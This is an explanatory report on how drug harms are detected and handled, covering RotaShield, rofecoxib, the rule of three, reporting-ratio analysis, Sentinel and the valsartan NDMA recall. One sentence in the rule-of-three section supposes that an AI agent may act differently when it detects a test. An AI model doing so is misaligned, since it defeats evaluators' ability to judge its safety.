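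*EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017), a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, attributes the revision of the European guideline to this trial. The new version took effect in February 2018. It covers trials that combine several parts, such as single and repeated doses, according to ECRIN's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). The European Medicines Agency's *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017) explains that the new version also gives guidance on when to stop a study, how to review safety data as they come in and when to move to the next dose. This guidance would matter most for a harm that builds up over days.

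### Why the harm stopped at six

The British regulator suspended the TGN1412 trial the next day, and there was nobody else to trace. Staff knew who had received the drug, how much and at what minute, whereas the FDA had no such record after Merrell's thalidomide trials. The six men were also under observation near a hospital's intensive care unit, which served as a fallback even though nobody had planned for six emergencies at once. The statisticians recommended that any trial with even a remote risk of a cytokine storm take place in a hospital with an intensive care unit.

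Staged exposure deliberately puts some people at risk before others, which is hard to defend unless those people understand and have accepted the risk. The men had agreed to take part, but their consent was imperfect. As far as the working party could tell, nobody had explicitly told them that only two of the eight would get a placebo, and the ethics committee had found a draft of the information sheet too technical.

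The harm also could not spread from one man to another, so the drug could injure only those who received it. Keeping a trial small does not limit the number of people harmed when the thing being tested can harm people outside the trial. A small trial also cannot reveal very rare harms, which may appear only after approval.

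## RotaShield and rofecoxib: harms found after approval

The FDA approved RotaShield and rofecoxib within nine months of each other, and both caused harms that came to light after approval. RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, caused a rare bowel obstruction, and officials suspended it in less than a year. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, caused heart attacks, a much more common harm, yet it stayed on sale for more than five years.

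### What a clean trial rules out

If a drug harms each user with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* users is harmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, a trial with no cases is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, 3/*n* is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate, as long as *n* is above 30.

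| People who took the drug, with no cases | Rates the trial excludes | Cases still possible among a million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Up to 100 |

The limit is much weaker for any subgroup. If 300 of the 3,000 people were over 75, the trial excludes only rates above 1 in 100 at that age. The rule can also overstate a risk. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a reaction appears only after approval, regulators want companies to state its frequency using 3/*n*, not the number of reports. If 300 people took a drug in trials, its warning could then give a frequency of up to 1 in 100 for a reaction that affects 1 in 100,000 users.

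The calculation assumes that the people in the trial resemble those who will later take the drug in age, illness, other medicines and length of treatment, and that staff would have recognised and recorded any case. Both assumptions are often doubtful for drugs. A clean test record is even weaker evidence that an AI agent is safe, because the agent will be given tasks in use that no tester tried and may act differently when it detects a test.

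The rule of three applies only when no cases have been observed. If a harm also occurs without the drug, researchers have to decide whether the difference between the two groups is due to more than chance.

### Fifteen reports

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In the late 1990s it led to about 50,000 hospital admissions and 20 deaths a year in the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The FDA licensed Wyeth's rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. Infants swallowed three doses, at two, four and six months. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that 600,000 children received the vaccine within nine months.

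The harm was *intussusception*, in which one segment of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, which can be fatal if untreated. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, reports that the trials before licensing found five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls. The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but with only six cases, a split at least this uneven would occur almost 40% of the time even if the vaccine were harmless.

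Three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, so officials took the possibility seriously. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and the CDC's advisory committee asked for monitoring. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that a search term for it was added to the national reporting system. The FDA also required Wyeth to pay for a follow-up study at Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in California. Strictly speaking, then, the harm had been foreseen as a possibility.

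Doctors, manufacturers and parents can all send reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA and the CDC run together. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) states that VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. In the previous eight years it had received four for all other vaccines together. By early July the total for RotaShield had reached 15. Eight of the infants needed surgery to free the bowel, and one lost 18 centimetres of it, but all recovered.

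Fifteen reports were not clearly more than would be expected by chance. Before the vaccine, about 51 in every 100,000 infants in New York were hospitalized with intussusception each year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield. The CDC calculated from these figures that 14 to 16 infants would develop the condition by coincidence in the week after a dose. VAERS had received only about a dozen reports of cases that began in that week.

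The true number of cases was probably higher than the 15 reported, because doctors never report every case. The timing was also worrying, because 12 of the 15 infants fell ill between three and seven days after a dose, most of them after the first dose. Coincidental illnesses would be spread more evenly over the following weeks. But reporting bias could also explain this pattern, since doctors are more likely to blame a vaccine given last week than one given two months ago.

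The CDC therefore looked for data that did not depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. Among 9,802 infants vaccinated at Kaiser, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that of unvaccinated infants, but this figure was based on a single case, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, 5 of 18 infants with the condition had received RotaShield, all within the previous two weeks. Neither result was conclusive alone, but on 16 July 1999 the CDC recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine until November.

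Suspending RotaShield was a good example of waiting when a delay does little harm and better evidence is coming soon. The next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so few infants would catch the disease during the pause, and larger studies would report within months. The suspension was also easy to carry out, because doctors gave the vaccine themselves and nobody had to recall packages from patients' homes.

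The larger studies confirmed the harm. One, in 19 states, compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not, and found the risk was 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose. The other followed 463,277 children, 56,253 of them vaccinated, and found a risk 30 times as high in the same period. Both confidence intervals were wide, from about 10 to over 100, but well above 1. Iskander and colleagues put the overall excess at between one in 5,000 and one in 11,000 vaccinated infants. Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in October 1999.

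Some researchers suggested that the vaccine had only brought forward obstructions that the infants would have had anyway. If so, vaccinated infants should later have had fewer obstructions than unvaccinated infants. In the large cohort, the two groups had the same risk from three weeks after vaccination, which counts against the idea.

RotaShield was suspended ten and a half months after it was licensed and about seven months after the first reports of bowel obstruction. At one extra case per 10,000 infants, the vaccine would have caused about 60 obstructions among the 600,000 infants who received it. At that rate, continuing to vaccinate nationwide would have caused several hundred more each year.

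*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012) notes that defenders of American vaccine safety regularly cite this case as proof that the system works. The case shows that voluntary reports can confirm a suspicion quickly. It is weaker evidence that they catch harms nobody has thought of, because officials already knew what to search for. A better example of that is McBride, who came to suspect thalidomide after seeing defects in three babies in Sydney.

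### A trial of 70,000 infants

Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when Wyeth withdrew RotaShield. Nobody knew how RotaShield caused the obstruction, so Merck could not show from biology that its own vaccine was safe. It had to run a trial large enough to find out. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes that trial in detail.

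Intussusception is so rare that 60,000 infants, half given the vaccine and half a placebo, would produce only about eight cases in the weeks after their doses. Merck planned to enroll at least 60,000 infants and allowed for more in steps of 10,000, up to 100,000. It would stop enrolling when the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 10 or lower. With eight cases, this required no more than four in the vaccinated group. The trial enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries and lasted four years.

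A trial this large could injure many infants if the vaccine was harmful, so staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose. An independent board looked up which group each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it came in, and compared the running total with limits fixed in advance. In Merck's simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of crossing a limit, while a vaccine that multiplied the risk by six or more would almost certainly have crossed one. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk would have crossed one at least 85% of the time.

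RotaTeq passed its trial, and the FDA licensed it in 2006. A rival vaccine, Rotarix, had a trial of similar size. According to *Childhood Intussusception*, studies after licensing in some countries found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants given either vaccine, a tenth to a fifth of RotaShield's rate. The trials gave each vaccine to about 35,000 infants, too few to detect so small an effect.

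Merck's design also depended on knowing which harm to look for. The company chose the infants' ages, the dates of the telephone calls and the limits for stopping the trial to suit intussusception. The board reviewed other serious illnesses every six months, but a trial of 70,000 designed around one condition may not be much better than an ordinary trial at finding a different, slower harm. Few companies could afford such trials for every product. Glass and colleagues point out that the trials of two later Indian vaccines had fewer than 10,000 infants each, too few to detect a low risk of bowel obstruction.

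### What the withdrawal cost

When Wyeth withdrew its vaccine, rotavirus was killing an estimated 600,000 children a year, nearly all of them in poorer countries. According to Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, the withdrawal was an attempt to avoid rare injuries in the United States, but it held back protection for children in Africa and Asia, who faced a far greater danger.

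A rough calculation supports them. Suppose RotaShield had prevented only a tenth of those deaths, or 60,000 a year. If the vaccine caused one obstruction per 10,000 infants and every obstruction was fatal, doctors would have had to vaccinate 600 million infants a year to cause as many deaths, which is several times the number born worldwide.

Even in the United States, the balance may have favoured the vaccine. Vaccinating all of the roughly four million infants born each year would have caused about 400 obstructions, most of them treatable. Severe rotavirus illness put about 50,000 children in hospital each year, and in trials the vaccine prevented 61 to 91% of it. But parents and doctors are less willing to accept harm they cause by vaccinating a healthy baby than harm from an infection.

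The number of deaths RotaShield would have prevented is hard to estimate. *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* mentions the shortage of data on how well it worked in developing countries and the political and ethical objections to using it there. Later rotavirus vaccines prevented 85 to 95% of severe disease in rich countries but only 50 to 64% in trials in Africa and Asia. The World Health Organization required those trials before it recommended the vaccines worldwide in 2009, and it might have required similar trials for RotaShield. The gap in the market after RotaShield's withdrawal also encouraged Indian companies to develop vaccines that cost less than a dollar a dose.

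Still, seven years passed before the United States had another rotavirus vaccine, and poor countries waited longer. The CDC had good reason to pause vaccination in the summer of 1999, when a pause would do little harm. The same reasoning does not support a permanent withdrawal everywhere. By October the risk was known fairly well, so waiting longer would add little information, and in countries where rotavirus killed many children, each season of delay meant more deaths.

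### Rofecoxib and the missing placebo group

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can cause bleeding and ulcers in the stomach. Merck designed rofecoxib to block COX-2 and leave COX-1 mostly alone. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999.

As with RotaShield, someone had thought of rofecoxib's possible harm, in this case to the heart, in advance. *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* explains that drugs of this kind lowered the body's output of prostacyclin, which helps keep blood from clotting, and that this had alerted researchers before any clinical results came in.

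After approval, Merck ran the Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research (VIGOR) trial to show that rofecoxib spared the stomach. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen. Serious stomach and bowel problems were about half as common with rofecoxib. But 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, or roughly 20 heart attacks against 4 in groups of about 4,000. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* reports that cardiovascular events overall were 2.37 times as frequent with rofecoxib, and that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

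The trial had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib causes heart attacks or that naproxen prevents them. Merck's investigators preferred the second explanation. It had some basis, because aspirin prevents some heart attacks by making blood less likely to clot, and naproxen acts on the same pathway. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes the idea as speculation by the trial's authors.

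The size of the difference made the naproxen explanation hard to believe. If rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented about four in five heart attacks, much more than aspirin does. Naproxen could have accounted for part of the gap, but rofecoxib would probably still have caused the rest. The patients were healthier than many later users because Merck had excluded people with active, severe heart disease. But they also took a high dose, 50 mg a day, so supporters of the drug could argue that ordinary users ran less risk.

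The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that scientists urged the agency to require more safety trials, but it asked only for label changes, which appeared in April 2002. *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that a 2002 analysis that used unpublished FDA data again found significantly more serious clotting events with rofecoxib.

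Doctors who relied on medical journals got incomplete information. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that the VIGOR article they had published contained inaccurate data. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critique of ghostwriting in medicine, describes another Merck trial whose published report left out some participants' deaths. That report's first author said that Merck had written the initial draft and that he had used the heart data the company gave him.

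The placebo comparison came from the Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx trial (APPROVe), in which Merck tested whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel growths that sometimes become cancer. The participants did not need a painkiller, so half of them could take a placebo for years without hardship. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. The rate was 1.5 events per 100 patients each year on rofecoxib, 1.92 times the placebo rate of 0.78. The difference became significant only after 18 months of treatment.

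The safety board recommended ending the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, as Nissen (2006) recounts in *ADAPT*. The decisive evidence was a by-product, because Merck ran the trial in the hope of selling rofecoxib for a new purpose. Without that trial, the argument about naproxen might have lasted for years. A regulator could have settled it sooner by asking for a placebo trial in 2000, when the doubt arose.

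Other COX-2 drugs soon came under suspicion. In December 2004 Pfizer ended a similar polyp trial of celecoxib, which also showed more heart problems. However, an earlier trial had found no significant difference between celecoxib and two older painkillers, and *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* calls the evidence on it conflicting. Celecoxib stayed on the American market.

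Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib injured, because a heart attack caused by the drug looks the same as any other and the cases can't be counted directly. The most widely repeated figures come from Graham and colleagues (2005). *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports them as up to 120,000 cardiovascular events that the drug may have caused in the United States, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal. Researchers make such an estimate by multiplying the number of users by the extra risk for each, which depends on the relative risk, the dose, the length of treatment and the patients' underlying risk of a heart attack. If the true relative risk were 1.3 rather than 1.9, the number of extra events would fall by two thirds.

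### Why doctors noticed one harm and missed the other

In APPROVe, rofecoxib caused about 72 extra events a year for every 10,000 patients. RotaShield caused about one extra obstruction for every 10,000 infants. Rofecoxib's harm was more common but took more than six times as long to stop, mainly because individual doctors could not detect it.

At the rates in APPROVe, a doctor with 100 patients on rofecoxib would see one or two heart attacks or strokes in a year, instead of about one without it, and the drug's effect might appear only after many months. A doctor who treats a three-month-old with a blocked bowel five days after a vaccination has much more reason to suspect the vaccine, because the condition is very rare and the interval is short enough to remember.

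| | RotaShield | Rofecoxib |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Bowel obstruction in infants | Heart attack and stroke |
| Usual rate without the product | About 1 in 2,000 infants a year | About 1 in 130 a year in APPROVe |
| Increase | About 30-fold or more, for a few days | About twofold, over years |
| Extra cases | About 1 per 10,000 infants | About 72 per 10,000 patients a year |
| Evidence that settled the matter | Voluntary reports, then targeted studies | Randomised trial with a placebo |
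| Time from approval to removal from use | 10.5 months | 5 years and 4 months |

For the same reasons, voluntary reports are likely to miss some other harms. Iskander and colleagues say that disorders that develop slowly, and harms much rarer than RotaShield's, are more difficult to detect. The old oral polio vaccine, for example, paralysed about one person per million doses, which is so rare that only a system covering a very large population can detect it.

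Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, tested how badly voluntary reporting failed with rofecoxib by searching the World Health Organization's global database for reports of heart attacks. The first report they found dated from late 2003, and the number did not pass the usual threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The database eventually held 2,422 reports, about 93% of them for heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only afterwards.

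Their search may have undercounted early reports, because the terms they list are narrow and could have missed reports filed under broader ones. The FDA had already reviewed notifications of possible heart problems with rofecoxib in February 2001. But the late surge in reports is hard to explain except by publicity. Doctors reported the harm once they had read about it, and Patadia and colleagues suggest that lawyers may also have encouraged patients to report it.

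### Comparing reports with other reports

Analysts cannot calculate a rate of harm from voluntary reports alone, so they use *disproportionality analysis*, which compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the corresponding share for all other drugs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Reports of bowel obstruction | All other reports | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
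| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Bowel obstruction makes up 3% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of the other reports. Dividing the first by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of 6. Some analysts prefer the *reporting odds ratio*, which here is (30 × 99,500)/(970 × 500), or about 6.2. Analysts usually treat a ratio well above 1 as a signal if enough reports support it. Several common methods also move ratios based on only a few reports towards 1, so that two or three odd cases do not produce a signal.

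The method can reveal a harm that nobody predicted, because a computer can calculate the ratio for every combination of drug and reaction in the database. Uniform under-reporting also doesn't change the ratio. If doctors report only a tenth of the reactions to every drug, every number in the table shrinks by the same factor and the ratio remains 6.

Uneven reporting distorts the ratio more. If doctors notice obstructions after the new drug but attribute heart attacks to age, heart attacks may make up the same share of its reports as of other drugs' reports. The ratio for heart attacks will then be 1 even if the drug doubles the risk. Conversely, if news stories prompt 300 more reports of obstruction, the ratio for obstruction rises from 6 to about 51 even though the risk hasn't changed. Something similar happened with rofecoxib, whose score in the global database rose from about 3 to 48 in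 the two years after its withdrawal.

Reports of a drug's other side effects can also hide a signal. If the new drug causes stomach upset in many patients and doctors submit another 1,000 reports of it, obstruction falls to 1.5% of the drug's reports and the ratio drops to 3.

A high ratio may also have a cause other than the drug. *The Real‐World Safety Profile of Temazepam* lists 208 reports of completed suicide among users of the sleeping pill, with a reporting odds ratio of 13.6. People who cannot sleep are more likely to be depressed, so the ratio might be high even if the pill had no effect on mood. An analyst would need to compare temazepam users with similar patients who took something else.

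The share of harms that doctors report also varies widely. Iskander and colleagues estimate that VAERS eventually received reports of about half the cases of intussusception after RotaShield. That share was unusually high because the label had asked for reports and the suspension was in the news. The CDC had 15 reports when it made its decision. By the end of 1999, there were 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August.

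### Searching health records

Health records avoid some of these problems, because hospitals record a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects a drug. Patadia and colleagues went back to records covering 30 million people in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and found that heart attacks were already 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use in the third quarter of 2000, four years before the withdrawal.

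The researchers chose this drug and this harm because they already knew the two were linked. An analyst in 2000 would have had to search thousands of combinations of drugs and harms, and at the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 pairs with no real link would produce about 500 false alarms. She would also have waited six months to a year for the data. Above all, the method did not correct for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who did not. People with painful joints are older than average, so some of the 4.5-fold difference probably came from age and illness. The ratio later settled at about 2, close to the result of APPROVe. The records could have justified an urgent trial in 2001, but probably not a withdrawal.

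Congress changed the law partly because of rofecoxib. Until then, the FDA could do little about a drug already on sale except try to remove it. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 allowed the agency to order safety studies and label changes after approval, and to require restrictions on use like those it had arranged for thalidomide. The Act also directed the FDA to build a system for searching health data.

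The result was *Sentinel*, which the agency began in 2008. The FDA sends the same query to insurers and health care organisations, which keep their own records and return only summary results. Patadia and colleagues report that by 2016 the database covered 178 million members.

A system of this size could quickly gather enough data on a drug like rofecoxib. At the rates in APPROVe, about 3,400 patient-years in each group give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If 100,000 members started the drug, they would supply that much in two weeks, although an effect that appears only after 18 months of use could not be detected sooner. More records also make an estimate more precise without removing its bias. If doctors give a new painkiller mainly to frail patients, 178 million records will give a precise estimate of its users' higher heart attack rate, even if the drug is not the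 cause.

Sentinel works best for testing a specific suspicion. An official who suspects that a drug causes strokes can check within weeks, whereas before 2008 she might have needed a new study. If no one has imagined a harm, someone still has to notice it first, or run a broad search and check the many false alarms it produces.

### Studies promised at approval

Regulators often approve a drug on condition that the company does further studies. The Kaiser study of RotaShield was one of these. Its evidence was limited when the CDC asked for it in 1999, but the study was already under way and could provide figures within weeks.

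Many such studies are late or never happen. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites Moore and Furberg's count of the studies promised for new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments (31%) and submitted another 8 for review. The other 51 were unfinished or not yet begun. Some of these may have been long studies that were still on schedule, and the count covers only drugs approved in one year. But patients had been taking the drugs for up to five years while questions that the regulator considered important remained unanswered.

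Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to pay for a study, like the company in Grant and Quiggin's model that can get approval without one. Carpenter and Ezell describe one opposing incentive. A drug company expects to bring more products to the same regulator, and new drugs are usually more profitable than old ones, so it has reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. The 2008 figures suggest that this incentive was often not enough.

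A regulator could make an approval expire unless the company submits the study by a fixed date. This would work only if companies believed the regulator would let the approval expire, and doing so would take the drug away from patients who may depend on it, with no new evidence that the drug is dangerous.

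## Valsartan: recalling a drug for a contaminant nobody had tested for

In July 2018, companies around the world began recalling some versions of valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure, because a Chinese manufacturer had been supplying them with valsartan that contained a probable carcinogen. The manufacturer had changed its production process six years earlier, and nobody had noticed that the new process also made the carcinogen. Valsartan itself was sound and is still on sale, whereas RotaShield and rofecoxib were harmful as designed, so their makers stopped selling them.

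### A cheaper process

Many companies that sell valsartan tablets buy the active ingredient from a chemical manufacturer. One of these suppliers, Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, approved a new process in November 2011. The FDA noted in a warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), that the company had wanted to raise its yield and lower its costs.

The valsartan molecule contains a ring of one carbon and four nitrogen atoms. Huahai built this ring with an azide, a reactive and poisonous compound, and then destroyed the leftover azide with nitrous acid. The new process used the solvent dimethylformamide. According to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Assessment report* (2019), some of the solvent probably broke down into dimethylamine, which reacted with the nitrous acid to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). NDMA is one of a family of compounds called *nitrosamines*. It causes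 cancer in several species of laboratory animal, mainly in the liver.

Huahai told the FDA that predicting NDMA "required an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA replied that the company should have considered what the solvent's breakdown products might turn into. According to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*, the agency's leaders had earlier suggested otherwise. EMA cites a 1967 paper on a closely related reaction, so the chemistry was not new. The harm was therefore probably foreseeable, although Huahai was not the only manufacturer to miss it.

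### A peak that looked like noise

Chemists check the purity of a batch by chromatography, which separates a sample into its components and records each one as a peak on a chart. They compare the peaks with those of the impurities they expect from the process. Nobody expected NDMA, so there was no limit for it and no test sensitive enough to measure it reliably.

A general limit on unidentified impurities would not have helped, because NDMA is dangerous in very small amounts. Huahai's batches contained 60 parts per million of NDMA on average, 200 times the limit EMA later set. EMA mentions a manufacturer whose general limit allowed up to 1,000 parts per million of another, apparently harmless nitrosamine in valsartan. The NDMA in Huahai's batches would have easily passed such a limit.

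The contaminant may still have shown up in test results. Charts from batches that Huahai made in 2012 to validate the new process had at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would appear. The company told FDA inspectors that it knew of a peak there and had considered it noise.

On 6 June 2018 a customer testing for leftover solvents complained to Huahai about an unknown peak, which turned out to be NDMA. *Understanding the molecular–pharmaceutical basis of sartan recalls focusing on valsartan* describes the discovery as incidental, since routine batch-release tests had not detected the contaminant. Reports from doctors would probably never have revealed it either, because even on EMA's worst estimate, the contaminated tablets would cause about three extra cancers over the lifetimes of 10,000 patients, about 3,300 of whom would get cancer anyway.

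### Estimating the danger

Once chemists had identified NDMA, regulators could try to calculate the size of the harm. EMA started from the dose that causes tumours in half of laboratory rats, 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so one 50,000th of that amount would cause cancer in one of every 100,000 people. For a person weighing 50 kg, this is 96 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day for 70 years, or about 2,450 micrograms in total.

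A patient on the highest dose, 320 mg of valsartan a day, might have swallowed 24.1 micrograms of NDMA daily for six years, or about 52,800 micrograms in total. This is 21.5 times the lifetime intake that corresponds to one extra cancer per 100,000 people, so the EMA estimated 21.5 extra cancers per 100,000 patients. It added 8 more per 100,000 for those who had also taken a second nitrosamine, N-nitrosodiethylamine (NDEA), for four years.

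In *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*, the FDA estimated a lower risk of one extra cancer among 8,000 patients, assuming the same dose of valsartan but only four years of use. The most NDMA that the FDA reported in a tablet was 20.19 micrograms, according to *Estimated Cancer Risks Associated with Nitrosamine Contamination in Commonly Used Medications*. With that amount and four years of use, EMA's calculation gives about one in 8,300, so the two agencies hardly disagreed about how dangerous NDMA is. EMA's first estimate is in its August 2018 *Update on review of recalled valsartan medicines*.

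| Estimate | Assumed use at the highest dose | Extra cancers per 100,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA, 2018 | 4 years | 12.5 |
| EMA, August 2018 | 7 years | 20 |
| EMA, 2019, NDMA alone | 6 years | 21.5 |
| EMA, 2019, NDMA and NDEA | 6 years of NDMA, 4 of NDEA | 29.5 |
| EMA, 2019, NDMA alone, starting from a lower dose in rats | 6 years | 9.6 to 14 |

Few patients took the highest dose of the most contaminated tablets for years. A study summarised by CIHR, Canada's public funder of health research, found that Americans used the recalled products for 178 days on average. At the daily intake EMA assumed, that would add fewer than two cancers per 100,000 patients, although some people may have had several such periods of use.

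Two cohort studies compared patients who had taken contaminated valsartan with those who had taken other valsartan. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* describes a Danish study of 5,150 people, 302 of whom developed cancer. The cancer rate was 1.09 times as high in the exposed group (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.41). A German study followed 781,000 people, according to the drug bulletin arznei-telegramm. It found no overall increase in cancer after three years of use, but liver cancer was 1.16 times as common in the exposed group (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.31).

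Neither study could test the official estimates of overall risk. About one person in three gets cancer, so 21.5 extra cases per 100,000 would raise the rate by less than a tenth of one per cent. The studies also followed patients for only a few years, and many cancers take longer to develop. The studies are therefore good evidence only against a much larger risk.

The liver result is harder to dismiss, because the liver is where NDMA causes most tumours in animals. But the 16% increase is larger than expected. If about one person in 100 develops liver cancer and all the extra cases EMA estimated were in the liver, the increase would be about 2%. The result may be due to chance or to other differences between the patients, or the estimate from rats may be too low.

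### From the factory to the medicine cabinet

The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I is for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II is for those that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Class III is for those unlikely to cause any harm. Valsartan fits Class II, because cancer is serious but few patients would get it from the tablets. The danger also affects whether a recall extends to wholesalers, pharmacies or patients. In 2018 the FDA could not order recalls of most drugs, so it relied on companies to agree to them.

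The companies then had to find the tablets. Manufacturers make drugs in numbered batches, or lots. A tablet maker records which of Huahai's batches went into each of its own lots, and which wholesalers bought those lots. The wholesalers record which pharmacies they supplied.

Tracing works only if investigators know which batches are bad, and at first they didn't. Huahai concluded that a single process was responsible, but the FDA then found NDMA in batches from another process that did not use the suspect solvent. The EMA found that reused solvents could carry nitrosamines into other products. More than two months after reporting NDMA, Huahai announced that some older batches contained NDEA. By the end of January 2019, European authorities had suspended the certificates of seven valsartan suppliers. Each discovery could lead to a new recall. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Mylan,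 which made its own valsartan, recalled every lot it had distributed in the United States between March 2017 and November 2018.

European authorities recalled all medicines containing Huahai's valsartan from pharmacies. In the United States, the FDA told patients to check whether their prescriptions came from a recalled batch, as The Hospitalist reported. American pharmacists often count tablets into their own bottles, which may not show the manufacturer's lot number, so patients whose bottles lacked it had to ask the pharmacy.

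Patients with recalled tablets needed a replacement, either valsartan from another supplier or a different drug. The recalling company has to check that its notice worked, usually by asking some or all of the wholesalers and pharmacies whether they received it and removed the product. It can also compare the quantity returned with the quantity shipped, but the two will never match because patients have already taken some of the tablets. Prescription data provide a separate check. In the study that CIHR summarised, use of the affected products fell sharply after July 2018, and more patients switched to related drugs.

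### Why patients were better off with contaminated tablets than with none

The FDA told patients to keep taking recalled valsartan until a doctor or pharmacist gave them a replacement, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The EMA also advised against stopping without medical advice. This advice followed from the estimates.

At EMA's figure of 24.1 micrograms a day, two more weeks of contaminated tablets add a cancer risk of about one in 730,000. If, for example, valsartan lowers a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke from 3% a year to 2.5%, two weeks without it would add a risk of about one in 5,200, which is 140 times as high. The heart attack or stroke would also happen within those two weeks, whereas the cancer might not appear for decades.

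By the same numbers, a recall could do more harm than the contaminant. If more than about one patient in 140 responded by going without treatment for as long as the others would have kept taking the contaminated tablets, the extra heart attacks and strokes would outnumber the cancers prevented. These figures are only illustrative, and stopping is less dangerous for a patient with mild high blood pressure, but the recall was still justified only if nearly everyone could get a substitute.

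Substitutes did run short. *Hypertension trials update* reports that the recall affected about 40% of valsartan patients in Germany. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) acknowledges that the recalls caused critical shortages. In 2019 the agency therefore gave manufacturers two years to change their processes. During that time they could sell valsartan with up to 0.3 parts per million of NDMA, the level EMA associated with one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. After that, the limit would be ten times lower, which EMA based on what laboratories could measure.

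### The search for other nitrosamines

In September 2019 European regulators told companies to review all medicines with chemically synthesised ingredients, including those nobody suspected of contamination. Companies had to assess whether nitrosamines could form, test the products at risk, and change any that contained too much nitrosamine. The regulators later extended the review to biological medicines, and moved the final deadline to October 2023 because sensitive tests took time to develop. The FDA adopted a similar three-step approach, according to *N-nitrosamine risk assessment in pharmaceuticals*.

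Another common drug, the heartburn medicine ranitidine, was already under suspicion because it appeared to produce NDMA as it aged, and perhaps inside the body as well. Replacing a few batches could not solve this, and the European Union suspended ranitidine medicines in 2020.

Regulators also learned that some drugs can react with traces of nitrite in the tablet to form nitrosamines. About 40% of marketed products may be vulnerable, judging by their chemical structure. Most of these nitrosamines have no good animal data, so since 2023 regulators have sorted them by structure into five groups, with limits from 18 to 1,500 nanograms a day. Regulators can temporarily allow higher levels in an important drug to keep it available. EMA reports that this later work disrupted few supplies, though it is judging its own performance.

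Like Merck's RotaTeq trial, the review covers only a known harm, so it offers little protection against other kinds of dangerous impurities.

### What a recall depends on

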